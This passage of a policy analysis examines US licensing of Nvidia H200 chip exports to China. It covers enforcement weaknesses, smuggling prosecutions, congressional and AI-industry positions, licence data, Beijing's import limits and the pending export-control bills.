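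DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar told the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and that the Chinese military had later used those models. If the military benefits this way, a buyer can keep every promise about who uses its chips and still help the military. However, the tenders do not show how much H200s would improve the military's tools. The military already has DeepSeek's existing models, so the sales would help it only to the extent that they improved later models.

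### Whether anyone can enforce the conditions

The conditions depend heavily on what Chinese buyers tell the exporter. A cloud company such as Alibaba would have to screen its own customers and report them to an American supplier, even against the Communist Party's wishes. CNAS calls this unrealistic. BIS has few inspectors, and they need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data centre in China. An inspector who got in could count the chips but not see who was using them over the internet. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that Commerce would rarely be able to prove that an exporter's certification was knowingly false.

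On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors in Texas unsealed a case that shows how people can use false statements to smuggle these chips. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that disguised the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme.

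Prosecutors also charged two other men. They allege that middlemen bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and that workers for one defendant, Fanyue Gong, then replaced Nvidia's labels in American warehouses with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The other defendant, Benlin Yuan, ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company and allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China. Neither man had been tried when the department announced the case. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, described the chips as "integral to modern military applications" on the same day that the administration was approving their sale.

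$160 million would buy about 6,000 chips at $27,000 each, less than 1% of the volume cap. Other evidence suggests that smuggling is much larger. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

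The Chinese military cannot get a licence, but large legal stocks of H200s inside China would give it a source that US customs officers could not intercept. Supporters could argue that the Texas case favours legal sales, because the smugglers were evading a ban and a Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. But this applies only to buyers who can get a licence.

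Commerce replies that the sales take place "under controlled conditions", a phrase ArentFox Schiff quotes from Kessler. The rule includes customer screening and laboratory tests, but the department has the most power before a shipment leaves. Afterwards its main threat is to refuse the next licence, which would deter a buyer who wants more chips, but only if BIS finds out about the diversion. CNAS suggests requiring chips to report their location, which would help to expose a chip that had moved but would not catch someone renting time on one that had stayed in place.

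### Who opposes the sales, and why

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis of the rule concludes that the United States should deny China all AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment takes the narrower view that what matters is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. By that standard, the cap is close to tolerable, and the danger is that BIS could raise it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council, is more concerned about bargaining power. She argues that imposing controls and then relaxing them taught Beijing that Washington backs down under pressure.

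Some of the criticism comes from Trump's own side. David Feith, who worked in both Trump administrations, told senators in June 2026 that policy on advanced chips had "become less clear". In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, he noted that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. The administration approved H20 sales the same month and H200 sales that December.

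Republicans have led much of the opposition in Congress. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, warned in December 2025 that H200s could help China catch up in total computing power and strengthen its military and surveillance. Senator Jim Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has focused on who receives the licences. When he released licence records in November 2026, he stressed approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent. His committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also accuses Nvidia of asking to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. However, some buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after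 BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

Democrats put more weight on the administration's motives. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren said that Huang "and his friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money from the sales, as Hendrix records. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was equally critical of chips reaching China, but he listed smuggling, middlemen in other countries and remote access as the problems, and a senator could agree with him on all three and still support licensed sales.

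The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three export-control bills with substantial support from both parties. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

### Anthropic and the other AI companies

Anthropic has been the most outspoken AI developer against the sales. Dario Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He expects a data centre to soon hold the equivalent of a country full of geniuses, and thinks it matters greatly which government controls it. The nuclear comparison overstates his case, since companies also use the chips for ordinary business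 and a single H200 has little strategic importance. It also doesn't account for Carnegie's distinction between small and large quantities of chips.

In a 2026 policy paper, the company called on democracies to defend their lead in computing power and blamed smuggling and foreign data centres for helping Chinese laboratories stay close, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in September the company endorsed the three bills and left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group that had asked Congress to drop them from the annual defence bill.

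Anthropic would gain commercially from tighter controls. Chinese developers compete with it, often at lower prices, and chips that do not go to China may go to companies like Anthropic. But it also took a risk by attacking Nvidia, its supplier and prospective investor. Two months before Davos, Microsoft and Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026*.

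Nvidia had already clashed with Anthropic over smuggling in May 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic had described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Huang's Senate testimony in December 2026 contradicted Nvidia's position on whether smuggling happens at all. Nvidia's broader answer to Amodei, which Huang gave Patel, is that China already has enough computing power to build dangerous models.

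Other American AI companies have been less direct. In August 2025, before the H200 decision, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his instinct was that export controls do not work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways round them. Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act later that year, which fits its interest as one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips. Google and Meta have been members of ITI, but a trade group's letter about three bills is weak evidence of either company's view on selling H200s to China.

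## What the licences and deliveries show about the disputed points

BIS licensed almost as many chips for China as outside analysts thought the volume cap would allow. Nvidia had probably sold only about a tenth of that number by the time it stopped shipping in November 2026, largely because the Chinese government would not let companies import more. There is therefore good evidence of how the US and Chinese governments behaved, but little evidence of the effects large sales would have had.

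### How strictly BIS reviewed the applications

The licence figures come from records covering December 2025 to May 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Companies asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%. The committee highlighted four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the number of chips approved for each.

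| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69.1% |

The volume cap would have kept BIS from approving most of the requests anyway, so the 26% approval rate does not by itself show that BIS was strict. CNAS's estimate of the cap works out at roughly 880,000 chips, counting AMD's more powerful MI325X as well as the H200, and BIS approved this many within five months of issuing the rule. The close match is partly luck, since the estimate could easily be off by 100,000, but BIS had used 88% of the allowance even if the cap was 1 million, the Council on Foreign Relations' figure. Some of the other 2.5 million requests may also have been pending rather than refused, and several exporters may have applied to supply the same buyer.

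BIS approved more chips for Tencent than the limit of 75,000 per buyer that officials had discussed in March. Tencent's approvals totalled 150,000 chips, while Alibaba's totalled exactly 75,000.

Chris McGuire, the former official who wrote the Council's analysis of China's chip deficit, said it was "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies the Pentagon had designated. The four companies' licences do add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, but the records list approvals rather than shipments, and Tencent had received only about 10,000 chips by August.

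Some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent was already on it when BIS issued the rule, so of the four, only Alibaba, Baidu and BYD could have joined after approval. If all three did, the share approved for companies on the list at the time falls to 17%, all of it Tencent's. That is still a large share for one listed company, and McGuire's question about whether Commerce seriously reviewed the security risks applies to Tencent regardless of when the others were listed.

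When the US began its review of H200 sales to China, an administration official promised that it would be thorough and "not some perfunctory box we are checking", according to The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. Other agencies had 30 days to comment, but Trump had the final decision. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections.

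The anonymous sources said the pressure came "in recent months", so it may have affected later applications more than those in the committee's records. BIS was still approving new buyers in July, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Earlier reports described the bureau as slow rather than hasty. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that it had lost dozens of experienced employees in a year and that turnover among its rulemaking and licensing staff was nearly 20%. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reported that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself and that approvals took months. Both descriptions could be true, because an official who handles every application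 can delay some and push others through. But the delays are weak evidence of careful review, because the bureau was short of staff to do it. In July BIS asked Congress for another $215 million, which would pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers, because its enforcement unit was "overburdened", according to the website Legis1.

The Commerce Department defended the approvals by pointing to the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". One of those conditions is that no party to a sale may be on BIS's Entity List, but Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in July that the department had added no Chinese companies to that list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than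 a decade.

Reuters had reported in June that Commerce was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. Kessler replied to his critics that enforcing the existing list was important. But an exporter could honestly meet this condition while selling to a company that American officials considered dangerous.

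### What Chinese companies wanted and what Beijing allowed

David Sacks said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200, and *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) repeated the remark in its coverage of the BIS rule. Sacks was right about the Chinese government but wrong about Chinese companies, whose suppliers later sought licences for millions of chips.

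David Peters, the Commerce official responsible for export enforcement, told the House committee on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any. Each purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission.

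Quaggin reported that Kessler told the committee on 14 July that shipments had begun but the quantity, including shipments to Hong Kong, was "trivial". According to Legis1, BIS had by then approved about $10 billion in H200 licences. That figure seems inconsistent with the records the committee later released, because 879,868 chips at Nvidia's reported price of about $27,000 each would cost nearly $24 billion. The $10 billion may have covered only some of the licences.

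Beijing relaxed its position slightly that month. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report by The Information summarised in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had licensed. The officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users.

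The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the Financial Times, adds that regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy off the mainland. The regulators pointed buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Small numbers had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

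Scarcity pushed up prices. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, or four times the price Nvidia had offered Chinese buyers for the chip alone. Universities could find cheaper chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a 21 October procurement result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000.

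Nvidia's accounts are the best guide to the total. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s. The 25% charge would be about $600 million if the chips' customs value equalled their sale price. Sales in the previous quarter would add to both figures, but they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

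Both numbers are estimates, and the number of chips is less certain. If Nvidia had charged the price in the university's procurement result, the same revenue would represent only 37,000 chips. Nvidia also reported one sales figure for all licensed Hopper products, which could include the weaker H20, a chip outside the tariff's performance bands. But the tariff applies when a chip enters the United States, not when a Chinese company buys it. If the chips in Hong Kong came through the United States for testing, as the rule requires, the government may have collected much more than $600 million.

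On the main estimate, Nvidia sold about 10% of the chips BIS had approved. Using Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's expected 2026 output, these sales would have added roughly a tenth to it instead of doubling it. The critics who warned that the rule would transform China's supply of computing power were describing the volume Washington had permitted, which was much larger than the volume Beijing permitted.

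### Dependence on Nvidia and the growth of Chinese chipmakers

Chinese companies still wanted American chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price was more than $35 billion, about 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the latest quarter. These were orders, not deliveries, but companies that had finished moving to Huawei's software would have had little reason to place them.

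However, Beijing restricted purchases. It allows some H200s for training but reserves inference for domestic suppliers. Laboratories can therefore keep using CUDA to develop their models, while Huawei gets the protected market that the sales were supposed to prevent.

Chinese chipmakers did gain market share. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. In August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the deliveries came "already too late for Nvidia", because domestic chips had captured the market.

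The 2026 deliveries cannot show whether Beijing would have pursued independence in any case, as Amodei argues, or whether an earlier American offer might have kept the market open. Washington blocked the H200 until December 2025 and Beijing held it back afterwards, so one government or the other shielded Chinese chipmakers throughout.

The licences and deliveries also don't show how open competition would affect Huawei. Companies had sought millions of chips, and the 89,000 sold were too few to have taken many customers from it. The rise in H200 server prices suggests that Chinese chips were not good substitutes for some uses, but prices could also have risen because demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips of any kind.

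### Whether the policy lasted

By November 2026 senior members of the administration were arguing publicly about chip controls. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump had approved new curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had delayed adding Singapore-based Megaspeed to an export-control list, although several other departments had supported this for months.

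Bessent also said Trump had made clear that China should not receive Nvidia chips above the H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). That is difficult to reconcile with the January rule, since the H200 is the H100's successor and has faster memory. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but it was an odd description of the policy from a cabinet member, since Trump had approved the H200 eleven months earlier.

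On 16 November BIS issued its rule restricting remote access through data centres abroad. Representative John Moolenaar welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule left the January policy on H200s in place but made that policy more important, because Chinese companies could no longer freely rent Blackwell chips abroad instead of buying older chips at home.

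The next day Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its sales forecast included none. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits and the political risk in Washington, where Congress was investigating the company, are more plausible explanations than a production shortage, since 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong. Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, could have been referring to either government when he said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

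Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but Nvidia had not announced any new H200 shipments to China by early December. The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported on 28 November that the restrictions on Nvidia's China business showed no sign of easing. The rule and the licensing process were still in place, but almost no trade was taking place under them.

Congress could go further and restrict the sales by law. In July the Senate was preparing to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Chinese embassy objected that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served nobody's interest. China was itself holding up H200 imports at the time, but it had more to lose from the MATCH Act, which covers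 the machines Chinese factories need to make their own chips.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and negotiators can change or remove provisions until the final vote.

Of the three bills, the MATCH Act would not affect H200 sales, and the Chip Security Act would impose stricter requirements on licensed sales without forbidding them. The AI OVERWATCH Act could allow Congress to block H200 sales, depending on the performance threshold in the final text. If Congress adopted the January rule's limits as the threshold, the act would cover Blackwell chips and leave decisions on H200 sales to BIS. If it adopted the 4,800 TPP threshold from BIS's general controls on advanced chips, Congress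 could block sales of both.
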